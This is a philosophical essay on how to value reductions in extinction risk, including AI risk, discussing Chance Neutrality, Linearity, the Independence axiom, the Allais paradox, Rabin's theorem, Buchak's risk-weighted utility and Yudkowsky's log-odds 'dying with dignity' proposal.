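The same principle is behind the swamping problem in the theory of knowledge. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it is likely to be true, either because it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs or because the evidence makes it likely. Some also hold that truth is the only fundamental source of a belief's value. Most people would rather have a justified true belief than a lucky guess that is true. For these reliabilists, that means preferring a true belief that had a high chance of being true to one that had a low chance. Critics say this is irrational, because once a belief is known to be true, its truth "swamps" whatever chance it had.

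In *Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew illustrates the critics' reasoning with an example. Someone finds a lottery ticket in the street. It comes from one of two lotteries, which have 10 and 100 tickets and pay the same prize. Before she knows the result, it makes sense for her to hope that the ticket comes from the smaller lottery, but once she knows that it has won, it seems senseless to care which lottery it came from. Pettigrew points out that the critics are assuming Chance Neutrality. If Stefánsson and Bradley are right that rationality does not require Chance Neutrality, the critics' objection fails.

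But these reliabilists also need Linearity, because they connect justification with value by saying that a belief that is likely to be true has a high expected value. They could not give up Chance Neutrality if that always meant giving up Linearity. Pettigrew shows that it does not, because the effects of past chances on the values of true and false beliefs can cancel out. He accepts that this does not prove that a person with such values is rational, but he thinks critics must now explain why she is not.

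However, the cancellation requires odd values. Suppose a true belief is normally worth 1 and a false one 0, but a true belief that had a 90% chance of being true is worth 1.05. Under linearity, a belief with a 90% chance of being true is worth 0.9, so a false belief that had that chance must be worth −0.45, because 0.9 × 1.05 − 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9. A careful person's rare mistakes would have to be much worse than ordinary ones, though we usually think that care excuses a mistake.

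The required values are even stranger for a catastrophe. Suppose survival is worth 100 after no risk and 99 after a 1% risk. On the linear score, a 99% chance of survival is worth 99. Survival contributes only about 98 of this (0.99 × 99), so extinction, which has a 1% chance, would have to be worth 99 to make up the rest. That is as much as survival is worth. Rejecting Chance Neutrality while keeping the linear score is therefore logically possible, but hardly anyone who thinks that survivors lose something by having been at risk could accept the values it requires.

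### Is survival worth less after a risk?

Suppose survival is worth 100 if humanity was never at risk and 80 if it was at any risk at all, while catastrophe is worth 0. A prospect is then worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 at a risk of 20%, 0.9 × 80 = 72 at a risk of 10%, and 100 at zero risk. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% adds 8, but cutting it from 10% to zero adds 28. Of that 28, 8 comes from the higher chance of survival and 20 from the freedom from risk.

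Fear cannot be the reason for the loss of 20, since survival is supposed to be worth less even if nobody was afraid. A more promising reason is that people who gamble with everyone's lives wrong them even if the gamble succeeds. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still wronged the people he endangered. If survivors lose something for this reason, the loss depends on where the risk came from. A 10% risk from an asteroid would wrong nobody, but a 10% risk that an AI company took to beat its competitors might.

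A defender of Chance Neutrality can reply that recklessness depends on what people did and knew, which a full description of events already includes. The drunk driver would be just as reckless if, unknown to him, the roads were empty and he had no chance of hitting anyone. Perhaps survival by good judgement is better than survival by luck, as knowledge is better than a lucky guess. This is closer to caring about the chance itself, but it is hard to believe that the difference is worth a fifth of the value of human survival.

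It is even harder to believe that a tiny risk could harm survivors as much as a large one. If it did, removing a one-in-a-billion risk would be worth 20, as much as cutting a risk from 50% to 25%. The people who said they would refuse to risk taking the deadly pill, no matter how many harmless ones there were, seem to have something like this attitude towards their own lives.

The attitude would also make little difference if it applied to every risk of extinction. Asteroids alone keep the total risk above zero, so nobody could ever gain the extra 20. At every level of risk that humanity can reach, another percentage point of survival would be worth 0.8, and the valuation would be linear again. The attitude does make a difference if people care especially about risk from AI, which they could avoid by never building dangerous systems. Someone who valued survival at 80 after any AI risk would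 give up about a fifth of the value of survival to avoid a 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe, while someone who valued risk reductions linearly would give up a thousandth.

A more reasonable person might think that the loss grows with the risk. Suppose she values survival at 100 if there was no risk, and at 0.4 less for every percentage point of risk. The total value is then 0.5 × 80 = 40 at a 50% risk, 0.6 × 84 = 50.4 at a 40% risk, and 0.9 × 96 = 86.4 at a 10% risk. She values the cut from 50% to 40% at 10.4 and the cut from 10% to zero at 13.6. She still cares more about removing the last of a risk, but there is no sudden jump in value at zero.

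### Can a good chance make up for a catastrophe?

Someone else might value survival at 100 however great the danger was, but think a catastrophe is less bad if humanity had a good chance of avoiding it. This could explain why someone values a prospect at 100 times the square root of its chance of survival, and so cares more about a given reduction in risk when the risk is large than when it is small.

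We can work out how she must value a catastrophe. Let q be the chance of survival and c the value of a catastrophe that humanity had a chance q of avoiding. By the Principal Principle and Jeffrey's rule,

100√q = 100q + (1 − q) · c.

Solving for c gives

c = 100√q / (1 + √q).

If humanity's chance of avoiding the catastrophe was 80%, √q is about 0.894 and c is about 47. She must therefore think that extinction after an 80% chance of survival is nearly half as good as survival.

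This is hard to accept. Survival is worth 100 because of everything that people would go on to do and enjoy, yet she thinks that nearly half of this value remains when everyone is dead, simply because survival had been likely. Bizarrely, she would also rather learn that everyone has died after an 80% chance of survival than that everyone is still alive with a 20% chance, because she values the first at 47 and the second at 44.7.

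Bob's case does not help her. Bob is alive to appreciate that his father treated him fairly, and his sibling has the watch. Diamond's coin toss is fair because two patients need the same dose and only one can have it. If AI kills everyone, nobody is left to console, and nobody has gained what the others lost.

She might say instead that an earlier generation had at least done its duty by giving its descendants a good chance. But that is a judgement of the generation's conduct, which need not match the chance of survival it left. People could do everything in their power and leave only a 1% chance, or be careless and leave an 80% chance because the problem happened to be easy.

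She could also get the square root by leaving catastrophe at 0 and, like Ann, valuing survival more when there was more danger. But the figures are no more believable, because survival after a 99% risk would have to be worth 1,000, ten times as much as survival in complete safety.

### How far can a valuation depart from the linear score?

These examples illustrate a general limit. Let s be the amount that a past chance of survival q adds to or takes away from the value of survival, and let c be the amount that it adds to or takes away from the value of catastrophe. The prospect is worth

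q · (100 + s) + (1 − q) · c = 100q + [q · s + (1 − q) · c].

The part in square brackets is the difference between the prospect's value and the linear value, 100q. It is an average of s and c, weighted by the chances of survival and catastrophe, so it cannot be further from zero than both of them. A prospect's value can therefore differ from the linear value by no more than a past chance can change the value of a known outcome.

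The table shows the total value under the linear score and three of the other valuations.

| Risk of catastrophe | Linear | Any risk takes 20 off survival | Each point of risk takes 0.4 off survival | 100 times the square root of the survival chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 40 | 70.7 |
| 20% | 80 | 64 | 73.6 | 89.4 |
| 10% | 90 | 72 | 86.4 | 94.9 |
| 1% | 99 | 79.2 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
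| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A reader can use the limit to test a valuation without knowing the reasons behind it. The square root differs most from the linear value at a 25% chance of survival, which is then worth 50 instead of 25. Squaring the chance differs most at 50%, which is then worth 25 instead of 50. The largest difference is 25 in both cases, so anyone who holds either valuation must let a past chance change the value of survival or of extinction by at least 25, a quarter of the difference in value between survival and extinction. Anyone who finds this too much has to choose a valuation closer to the linear one.

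There is then little room for disagreement about the value of large risk reductions. Suppose a past risk can lower the value of survival by at most 1 and doesn't affect the value of catastrophe. A ten-point cut, whose linear value is 10, must be worth between 9 and 11, whatever the initial risk. If past chances could also add as much as 1, the range would be 8 to 12, because the values before and after the cut could each differ from their linear values by 1, in opposite directions.

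A small reduction can be worth far more than its linear score if it eliminates the risk. Suppose any risk lowers the value of survival from 100 to 99. A 0.1% risk then leaves a total value of 0.999 × 99 = 98.901, so removing it adds 1.099, which is 11 times its linear score of 0.1. Nearly all of that gain comes from being free of risk. Cutting a 2% risk to 1.9% would add only 0.099, because some risk would remain. A slight preference for having no risk can therefore largely determine whether to eliminate a very small risk, yet make almost no difference to the value of a programme that only reduces a larger one. If the loss instead grows in proportion to the risk, and the loss per percentage point is small, removing the last 0.1% is worth only slightly more than its linear score.

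### Log odds of survival

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed what looks like a much larger departure from the linear score. He thought humanity would almost certainly fail to control advanced AI and die as a result. He argued that people working on the problem should therefore aim to help humanity "die with dignity", and he measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival.

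The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 10% raises the odds from 1/99 to 1/9, which multiplies them by 11 and adds 2.40 to the log odds. Raising the chance from 50% to 59% multiplies the odds by only 1.44 and adds 0.36 to the log odds. Both improvements are nine percentage points, so they have the same linear score, but the first adds nearly seven times as much to the log odds.

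Log odds would give strange results as a measure of value. They treat the two ends of the scale alike, so raising the chance of survival from 90% to 99% also adds 2.40. Cutting a risk from 0.1% to 0.01% adds 2.30, slightly more than cutting it from 99% to 91%. Removing a risk completely adds an infinite amount, so cutting a risk from 10% to zero would be infinitely better than cutting it from 50% to 40%. By the limit above, a person could value prospects this way only if a past chance could change the value of survival or extinction by an unlimited amount.

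Log odds also create a problem when a gamble determines the chance of survival, as one of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out. Suppose a fair coin toss will leave humanity with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The overall chance of survival is 0.55%, which is better than a fixed chance of 0.5%. But the log odds after the toss will be either −6.91 or −4.60, an average of −5.75, while the log odds of a 0.5% chance are −5.29. Someone maximising average log odds would choose the fixed chance, even though it makes humanity less likely to survive.

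Yudkowsky does not seem to have meant that survival chances are worth their log odds. He recommended dignity as a way to view the problem, especially emotionally, for people who would find it hard to keep working if success only moved humanity's chances from about 0% to about 0%. He insisted that he still cared about survival as much as before. Answering the reader's objection, he said that in the long run one should aim for the highest probability of survival, and that improving the log odds is a short-term goal while that probability is very low. He compared this to a gambler who bets only part of her money at a time because she expects more opportunities to bet.

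A linear valuer can have a good reason to measure progress in log odds. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1% and ten projects would each double the odds. The first project alone raises the chance by only 0.1 percentage points. If all ten succeed, the chance is about 51%, but if one fails, it is about 34%, whichever one it is. The first project is therefore just as important as the last, and each adds the same amount to the log odds. But if the other projects do not go ahead, the first is worth only the 0.1 points it adds.

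Ladish's reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, also treats dignity as a motivational tool. Ladish reads Yudkowsky as making two separate claims, that people should maximise the log odds of survival and that "dying with dignity" is the right mindset for doing so. Ladish accepts the strategy for the sake of argument but finds the mindset depressing, because it suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. Ladish's alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a player who is losing badly "plays to her outs" by planning for the few cards that could still save her. Some readers wondered whether Yudkowsky's proposal, published on 1 April, was a joke, but Ladish had heard him say much the same on other days.

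A commenter on Ladish's post suggested a practical use for the original phrase. When two plans both seem to have no chance of success, people may still be able to tell which is more dignified. If so, dignity helps them notice improvements too small to estimate directly. Someone who values risk reductions linearly could use it for the same purpose.

Yudkowsky also suggested that how humanity dies could matter. He thought it would look better on our tombstone if someone had at least warned the managers of the fatal project. But someone who bravely gives a warning deserves credit for it even if it doesn't change the chance of survival. A person can value that courage and still think each percentage point of survival probability is worth the same.

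## Does rationality require linear valuation?

The theorem gives people a reason to value risk reductions linearly only if they accept Chance Neutrality. Defenders of linear valuation also argue from principles of rational choice, and their best-known argument of this kind relies on the Independence axiom. Suppose you would rather spend next week in Rome than in Paris. You then learn that you will travel only if a coin lands heads, and will otherwise stay home. You should still choose Rome, because you will stay home if the coin lands tails, whichever city you choose. In general, Independence requires that your preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

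The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists the sure-thing principle among the axioms of expected utility theory. The principle applies when you cannot influence whether some event happens. If you ought to choose an option supposing that the event happens, and also supposing that it does not, then you ought to choose it.

### What Independence implies about risk

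Suppose that delaying some technology would make survival a little less good, so that you find survival with the delay exactly as good as a 95% chance of survival without it. Independence lets you swap one for the other inside any larger lottery. A 60% chance of survival with the delay is then as good as a 57% chance without it, because 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. In the same way, we can turn any lottery into a single chance of the best outcome, and the lottery with the highest such chance is the best one. That is how expected utility theory ranks lotteries. (The full derivation also assumes that a rational person can rank all lotteries consistently, and that tiny changes in the chances never reverse a strict preference.)

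Independence restricts what a person may give up for equal cuts in risk. Assume that a delay makes no difference if everyone dies. Anyone who would accept the delay to cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to zero must prefer survival with the delay to a 90% chance of survival without it. They must then prefer a 60% chance of survival with the delay to a 54% chance without it, and therefore to a 50% chance, so they must also accept the delay to cut the risk from 50% to 40%. People who have no use for money after death violate Independence if they would pay more to remove the only bullet from a gun than to remove one of four.

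### A series of choices that ends in a loss

The usual defence of Independence is that people who violate it can end up paying for something they could have had for free. Consider a planner who would accept the delay to remove a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe. Now suppose that an asteroid has a 50% chance of destroying the Earth before anyone builds the AI. Humanity's chance of survival is then 50% if the planner plans to delay and 45% if not. The planner now prefers not to delay, because five percentage points seems too small a gain to justify the delay when the danger is so great anyway. This violates Independence, since the asteroid adds the same chance of catastrophe to both plans.

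Someone then offers her a binding agreement never to delay, for a small fee, payable today. She knows that if the asteroid misses, she will face only the 10% risk and will choose the delay. So without the agreement, she expects a 50% chance of survival with the delay, which she likes less than a 45% chance without it. She therefore pays the fee. But she could have had the same 45% chance for free by turning down the agreement and later refusing the delay. She is worse off by the fee than under that plan, whatever happens with the asteroid and the AI.

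Gustafsson argues in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that different versions of the axiom need different assumptions to defend them and give expected utility theory very different amounts of support. The asteroid example supports only a weak version, which rules out the planner reversing her preference. Expected utility theory also rules out her becoming indifferent between the two plans when the asteroid appears. Showing that this indifference would be irrational requires further assumptions, including that she can compare every pair of options.

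The planner might avoid the fee by resolving today not to delay and sticking to that plan once the asteroid has missed, even though she would by then prefer the delay. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson objects that only the options still open to the planner should matter when she makes the later choice, and that what she might have had earlier is a sunk cost. The economist Mark Machina had tried to answer the charge that such planners honour sunk costs. Gustafsson replies that Machina shows only that a person's earlier choices can affect how good her present options are, not that the options she passed up still matter.

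This argument is strong against a planner who cares only about what happens, because an asteroid that misses does not change what the AI or the delay would do. Someone who cares about past chances has a possible reply. If narrowly escaping an asteroid changes how good it is to survive afterwards, then "survival with the delay" is a different outcome with the asteroid than without it, and she need not have violated Independence.

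### The long run

An older argument is based on what happens over many choices. Suppose someone faces a hundred independent choices between saving one person for certain and taking an even chance of saving three people or nobody. If she always gambles, she will save 150 people on average, and the probability that she saves fewer than 100 is below one in a thousand. The more such choices she makes, the closer it is to certain that maximising the expected number of lives saved will save more people than always choosing the sure option.

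But if she faces the choice only once, she has an even chance of saving nobody. Tarsney (2019) reports in *Exceeding Expectations* that philosophers generally agree the long-run argument fails. Like the long-run argument for the Principal Principle, it guarantees success only over an infinite series.

Extinction creates a worse problem because it ends the series of gambles. Suppose humanity repeatedly takes a gamble with a 90% chance of making its future 20% better and a 10% chance of ending it. Each gamble raises the expected value of the future by 8%, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. After 50 gambles, the expected value is about 47 times its starting level, but the chance that humanity has survived is about 0.5%. A linear valuer may still approve of this policy, but she cannot defend it by appealing to its likely outcome, since humanity will almost certainly be extinct.

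In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao agrees that existing arguments do not favour maximising expected moral value over more cautious approaches, but offers a new one. Zhao argues that when people consider each decision as part of a larger series, all but the most risk-averse would prefer that we always choose the option with the highest expected value. To the extent that the whole series should guide each decision, we should therefore choose that option every time. This argument is convincing for a foundation that funds hundreds of small projects, whose successes and failures can offset each other. It is less convincing for a decision that could determine whether humanity survives, because no other decision in the series could make up for getting it wrong.

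### How uncertainty about everything else favours expected value

Expected utility is linear in probabilities but need not be linear in lives, so expected utility theory leaves open how much better it is to save three people than one. Tarsney finds this too permissive. The standard axioms do not even require a person to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten.

His solution uses only stochastic dominance, which nearly every theory of rational choice accepts. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of saving two people or killing one, and the alternative is to do nothing. Taken alone, neither option dominates the other, because only the gamble could save two people, while doing nothing is more likely to avoid a death. But suppose you care about the total amount of good in the universe and are very unsure how much there is apart from your choice. Say this background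 amount, measured in lives, is equally likely to be any of 1,000 consecutive whole numbers.

The gamble is more likely than doing nothing to reach a total of, say, 300. If it succeeds, it lifts a background total of 298 or 299 to at least 300, which adds ½ × 2/1,000 = 1/1,000 to the probability of reaching 300. If it fails, it lowers a background total of exactly 300 to 299, which subtracts ½ × 1/1,000 = 1/2,000. The same calculation works for any other total away from the ends of the range, but not at the bottom, where doing nothing guarantees at least the lowest possible total and the gamble does not. Tarsney therefore requires that the probabilities of extreme totals fall off gradually, at no more than an exponential rate. The gamble then dominates if the uncertainty is also wide enough.

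One of Tarsney's examples shows why such background uncertainty might matter. Methuselah is the only conscious being who will ever exist, and he must choose between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Then he learns that a magic box will later add or subtract a random number of years, which could easily be in the thousands. The certain option no longer guarantees him 100 happy years. With Tarsney's numbers, it gives him a 50% chance of at least that many, while the gamble gives him about 50.2%. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching every other total, so he no longer has a good reason to refuse it.

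For ordinary gambles, this requirement comes very close to maximising expected value. Tarsney imagines someone who is 95% confident that the background total lies within 500 lives of zero. A gamble with a 50% chance of killing one person and a probability p of saving two has a positive expected value if p is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 25.23%. The two thresholds are much further apart if the gamble could save 2,000 people instead of two. Its expected value is then positive if p is above 0.025%, but it dominates doing nothing only if p is above about 0.3%, which is 12 times higher.

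At very small probabilities, stochastic dominance no longer requires people to maximise expected value. Tarsney considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a tiny chance of an enormous future. If the background uncertainty spans about a billion lives, dominance cannot require taking the chance when its probability is below roughly one in a billion, however many lives are at stake. A reduction in extinction risk of 10⁻²⁰, as in the argument about 10⁵² future lives, would be far below that threshold. Tarsney thinks the uncertainty is much wider than a billion lives, because nobody knows how large the universe is or how many beings live in it, so the threshold may be lower.

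Tarsney's result also depends on what a person values. It applies to someone who adds the effects of her choice to everything else of value in the universe, and whose uncertainty about everything else is independent of her choice. A person who cares only whether humanity survives has no such background total. For her, stochastic dominance means only that a higher chance of survival is better, as Choice from Chance already required. Even for someone who cares about the whole universe, stochastic dominance rules out little if human extinction would be a large loss compared with her uncertainty about the rest. Tarsney therefore gives a good reason to follow expected value when funding small projects, and a weaker one when choosing how much to sacrifice to reduce a large risk of extinction.

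### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate Independence. In each of the four lotteries below, someone draws one of 100 tickets at random.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
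| Lottery 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, because it makes them a millionaire for certain. They also prefer lottery 4 to lottery 3, because they will probably win nothing in either case and lottery 4 has the larger prize. No utilities can produce both preferences. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers lottery 1 must then have

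u($1m) > 0.10 · u($5m) + 0.89 · u($1m),

and so 0.11 · u($1m) > 0.10 · u($5m). But anyone who prefers lottery 4 must have 0.10 · u($5m) > 0.11 · u($1m), which is the opposite. The two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever lottery one picks. By Independence, they should make no difference.

The paradox resembles the comparison between cutting a risk from 50% to 40% and cutting it from 10% to zero. Choosing lottery 1 over lottery 2 cuts the risk of winning nothing from 1% to zero, and choosing lottery 3 over lottery 4 cuts it from 90% to 89%. Both cuts are one percentage point, and both require giving up the same 10% chance of winning $5 million instead of $1 million. People who give up that chance only for the first cut show the certainty effect. Stefánsson and Bradley cite experimental evidence of the same pattern for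 losses, as Pratt and Zeckhauser did for the risk of death.

A person might defend these choices by saying that winning nothing in lottery 2 would be worse than winning nothing in lottery 4, because she would have given up a guaranteed $1 million. The difference can be small. Suppose she values $5 million at 100, $1 million at 90, and winning nothing when that was likely at 0. Lottery 4 is then worth 10 and lottery 3 is worth 9.9. If winning nothing were always worth 0, lottery 2 would be worth 90.1, slightly more than the 90 of lottery 1. But if winning nothing after a 99% chance of winning is worth −11, lottery 2 is worth just under 90, so it makes sense for her to prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2 and lottery 4 to lottery 3.

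Whether her preferences are a counterexample to Linearity depends on why winning nothing would be worse. If she would spend years regretting her choice, a linear valuer can count that regret as a harm, just like the fear of a catastrophe. Her preferences are a counterexample only if she would keep them knowing she would feel no regret, perhaps because she would forget the offer. The explanation from regret also does not apply to human extinction. If humanity took a 1% risk and AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to wish that humanity had chosen complete safety.

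### Rabin's theorem

Stefánsson and Bradley base their main argument against Linearity on a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. If Linearity is true, a person who turns down a bet with a positive expected gain must do so because extra money is worth less to her as she gets richer. Rabin showed that this explanation has absurd consequences, because the value of extra money to her would have to fall very quickly for her to turn down a small bet.

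Suppose a person refuses a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110, however rich or poor she is. On Rabin's assumptions, she must then refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any amount, even an infinite one. Even if she refuses a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $125 only when she has less than $300,000, with $290,000 she must refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $600 or gain $36 billion. Hardly anyone would refuse that bet, though plenty of people would refuse the small one.

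Stefánsson and Bradley explain the proof using a bet with equal chances of losing $10 and gaining $11. A person who refuses it must value the $11 she could gain no more than the $10 she could lose. The proof assumes that an extra dollar is never worth more to her than the one before it. The last dollar of the gain is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much to her as the dollar that would take her from $10 below her present wealth to $9 below it.

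If she would also refuse the bet when she was $21 richer, the same reasoning applies there, and the value of a dollar falls by another eleventh. By the time she has gained $200, an extra dollar is worth at most (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39%, of that first dollar of the loss. After about $2,100 it is worth less than a ten-thousandth. The values shrink so fast that they have a finite sum even if she gains infinitely many dollars. If the first dollar of the loss is worth 1, all the dollars she could ever gain are together worth at most

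10 + 21 × (10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + …) = 10 + 21 × 10 = 220.

The harm from losing another dollar, by contrast, grows by at least a tenth with every $21 she loses. By this rough calculation, a loss of about $170 therefore outweighs any possible gain. Stefánsson and Bradley report a more exact figure of $145.

If chances can be valuable in themselves, the absurd result does not follow. A person can refuse the small bet because she dislikes the risk, and still accept a risk of losing $1,000 for a large enough gain. Stefánsson and Bradley conclude that some rational preferences violate Linearity, so rationality cannot require it. Their argument also avoids the objection to the example of the two cancer patients, because it starts from preferences between gambles.

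### Do small bets refute Linearity?

The philosopher Brad Armendt doubts that many people would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, because someone rich enough would probably take it. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that we can easily imagine a person who always refuses, and that a theory of rationality should not require her to refuse the large bet too. They also think the bet of $100 against $125 is a more realistic example, since it concerns only people with less than $300,000.

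Another reply is that people may be loss averse, meaning that they dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. Suppose someone judges every bet by how it would change her present wealth, and counts each dollar lost as heavily as two dollars gained. At even odds, she refuses to risk $100 to gain $110, however rich she is, because losing $100 matters as much to her as gaining $200. But she will risk $1,000 for any gain above $2,000. She behaves as Stefánsson and Bradley think a reasonable person might, although she values every chance linearly.

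The counterexample needs a person who would refuse the small bet even without loss aversion, simply because she dislikes the risk. If loss aversion is rational, refusals that come from it are compatible with Linearity. Stefánsson and Bradley could answer that loss aversion is irrational, since what a person can do with her money depends on how much she has and not on how much she had yesterday. But then those refusals are irrational too, and we can't learn from them what rationality allows.

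A referee suggested to Stefánsson and Bradley that even a modest dislike of risk is a mistake, because a person who keeps refusing favourable bets will probably end up poorer. They reply that most people see nothing irrational in a little caution over small stakes, and that decision theory should generally fit the considered preferences of otherwise rational people. The appeal to the long run is also weak here, because someone who takes a hundred fair coin flips, each to win $110 or lose $100, expects to gain $500 but still has about a 31% chance of losing money overall.

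Tarsney's argument is a more serious threat. If a person cares only about her total lifetime wealth, her uncertainty about the rest of it acts like Methuselah's box. By Tarsney's method, if this uncertainty has the same shape as in his example about lives, and its 95% range extends more than about $3,300 either way, taking the bet of $100 against $110 stochastically dominates refusing it. Most people are much less certain than that about what they will earn and spend in a lifetime. (Strictly, dominance fails if her wealth could never fall below some amount.) Refusing the bet is therefore hard to defend if she cares only about her total wealth.

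She can still defend the refusal if she minds taking the risk, because the two options then differ in something she cares about besides money. Stefánsson and Bradley claim this, and Rabin's theorem does not settle whether such a person is rational. Stefánsson and Bradley's case depends on the judgement that a person may care about chances for their own sake, the same judgement that the examples of Ann and Bob were needed to support.

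### Rejecting Linearity while keeping Independence

Stefánsson and Bradley say they are attacking Linearity and Chance Neutrality, not Independence. They need not reject Independence, because it does not imply Linearity. Independence restricts which lotteries a person prefers, and two people can prefer the same lotteries while disagreeing about how much better one is than another.

The person who squares her chance of survival is an example. Suppose that when a lottery has more than two outcomes, she squares its linear value. She violates Linearity, but she ranks all lotteries with known chances as a linear valuer does, because squaring positive numbers never changes their order. She therefore satisfies Independence and can't be led into paying a needless fee, as the planner was. (If she instead squared the chance of survival and then subtracted a fixed amount for a delay, her choices could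 violate Independence.) She differs from a linear valuer when she is unsure of the chances, as in the earlier choice between a programme with a certain effect and one that might do twice as much or nothing.

However, the person in Rabin's theorem, unlike her, cannot be a linear valuer if the outcomes are amounts of wealth. No linear valuer could refuse the small bet at every level of wealth and accept the large one. Someone who does this must violate Independence or one of the other axioms that together entail expected utility theory. Independence is the obvious candidate, since the common preferences between Allais's lotteries also violate it.

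Stefánsson and Bradley could avoid this by including the chances in the description of each outcome, so that losing $100 after an even bet is a different outcome from losing $100 in some other way. But mixing two lotteries with a third would then change the chances, and therefore the outcomes, so Independence would hardly restrict an agent's preferences. Monotonicity had the same problem in the example of Ann and her mountains. The argument from a series of choices is therefore a real difficulty for anyone who departs from expected utility theory when choosing between lotteries with known chances, unless they care about the chances themselves.

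### From money to extinction

Stefánsson and Bradley set out to show that rationality does not require everyone to value all chances linearly. For this, they need only one case in which a rational person may refuse a small bet because she dislikes the risk. Such a case would not show that it is reasonable to value lives, or human survival, non-linearly. Stefánsson and Bradley see no good reason to think that people's attitudes to chances of money should match their attitudes to chances of good health, and they suggest studying each domain separately.

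Rabin's theorem has no direct counterpart for extinction. It compares small bets at many levels of wealth and shows that one utility curve cannot fit people's attitudes to both small and large amounts. When survival and catastrophe are the only two outcomes, there is no series of levels to compare, and no extra survival whose value could decline. Valuing the risk linearly then doesn't require anyone to turn down a $36 billion gain.

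Caution about one's own money also differs from caution on behalf of everyone. A person who turns down a favourable bet gives up only her own expected gain. But a planner leaves other people in more danger if she spends heavily to remove the last percentage point of AI risk when the same resources could have removed three points from some larger risk to humanity. If she does this because she likes being completely free of one risk, those people are entitled to ask why her preference should count for so much.

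The permanence of extinction makes it worse, which raises the value of every percentage point of risk reduction equally. Permanence is therefore not a reason to depart from linear valuation. Valuing a reduction from 10% to zero more than other ten-point reductions would have to be justified by a benefit that people get from complete safety but not from a smaller risk.

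## What if risk attitudes reweight the probabilities instead?

A person might give extra weight to removing the last ten percentage points of a risk even if complete safety brings her no special benefit and she doesn't care about past chances. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, set out in 2013, allows for this. In it, a person's attitude to risk affects how much each probability counts but doesn't change the values of the outcomes.

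Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows the appeal of such a theory with the example of Sheila, a keen birdwatcher who gets the same extra pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Expected utility theory recommends the second reserve, where the expected number is 50. Pettigrew thinks it would be quite rational for her to choose the certain 49. Diminishing marginal utility can't explain that choice, because each new species adds the same pleasure.

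### How the weighting works

Start with the value of the worst outcome, since a person is certain to do at least that well. Then add the improvement from the worst outcome to the best, multiplied by a weight instead of by its probability. If q is the chance of survival, the prospect is worth

u(C) + r(q) · [u(S) − u(C)].

The function r turns probabilities into weights. It rises continuously from 0 at a probability of 0 to 1 at a probability of 1, and its shape is up to the person. If r(x) = x, the result is the linear score. A risk-averse person might have r(x) = x², which gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.25. Sheila would then value the gamble at only 25 birds.

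With this function, raising the chance of survival from 50% to 60% adds 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 of the value at stake. Raising it from 90% to 100% adds 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

When there are more than two outcomes, rank them from worst to best and multiply each step up by the weight for doing at least that well. For three outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the prospect is worth

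u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) · (u₃ − u₂).

Reweighting the probabilities can change which policy is best. In the earlier example, strict surveillance cut the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 40%, but also cut the probability of a flourishing future from 25% to 20%. A flourishing future was worth 100, a bleak one 20 and catastrophe 0, so under linear scoring surveillance was worse, at 28 against 30. With r(x) = x², the prospect without surveillance is worth 0.25 × 20 + 0.0625 × 80 = 10. With surveillance it is worth 0.36 × 20 + 0.04 × 80 = 10.4, so the risk-averse planner accepts surveillance.

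### Is an attitude to risk a kind of desire?

The 0.11 and 0.19 match the figures for the person who values a prospect by the square of its chance of survival. On Stefánsson and Bradley's account, she can reach those figures only if past danger changes how good it is to survive, or how bad a catastrophe is. On Buchak's theory, survival can be worth 100 however great the danger was. Someone who follows it can accept both the Principal Principle and Chance Neutrality, and escapes the linear score by rejecting Jeffrey's rule that a prospect is worth the average of the ways it could turn out. Her valuation can therefore be far from linear even though past chances do not matter to her at all. (The theory permits the common choices in the Allais paradox, so it violates Independence and has to answer the argument about the planner who pays a needless fee.)

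Buchak thinks the risk function measures how a person organises the pursuit of their aims, and says it "corresponds neither to beliefs nor desires". Stefánsson and Bradley disagree, using her own description of a desire as something we try to make the world fit. A man who values every dollar equally may still prefer $5 to an even chance of $10 or nothing, and he will refuse bets and hedge his risks to get what he prefers. Stefánsson and Bradley conclude that his attitude to risk is a desire about how chances are spread.

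This does not quite refute Buchak, who could say that an attitude to risk helps to produce desires without being one. A belief that it will rain does the same when it makes someone want to have an umbrella with her. A more useful question is which choices would distinguish the two theories.

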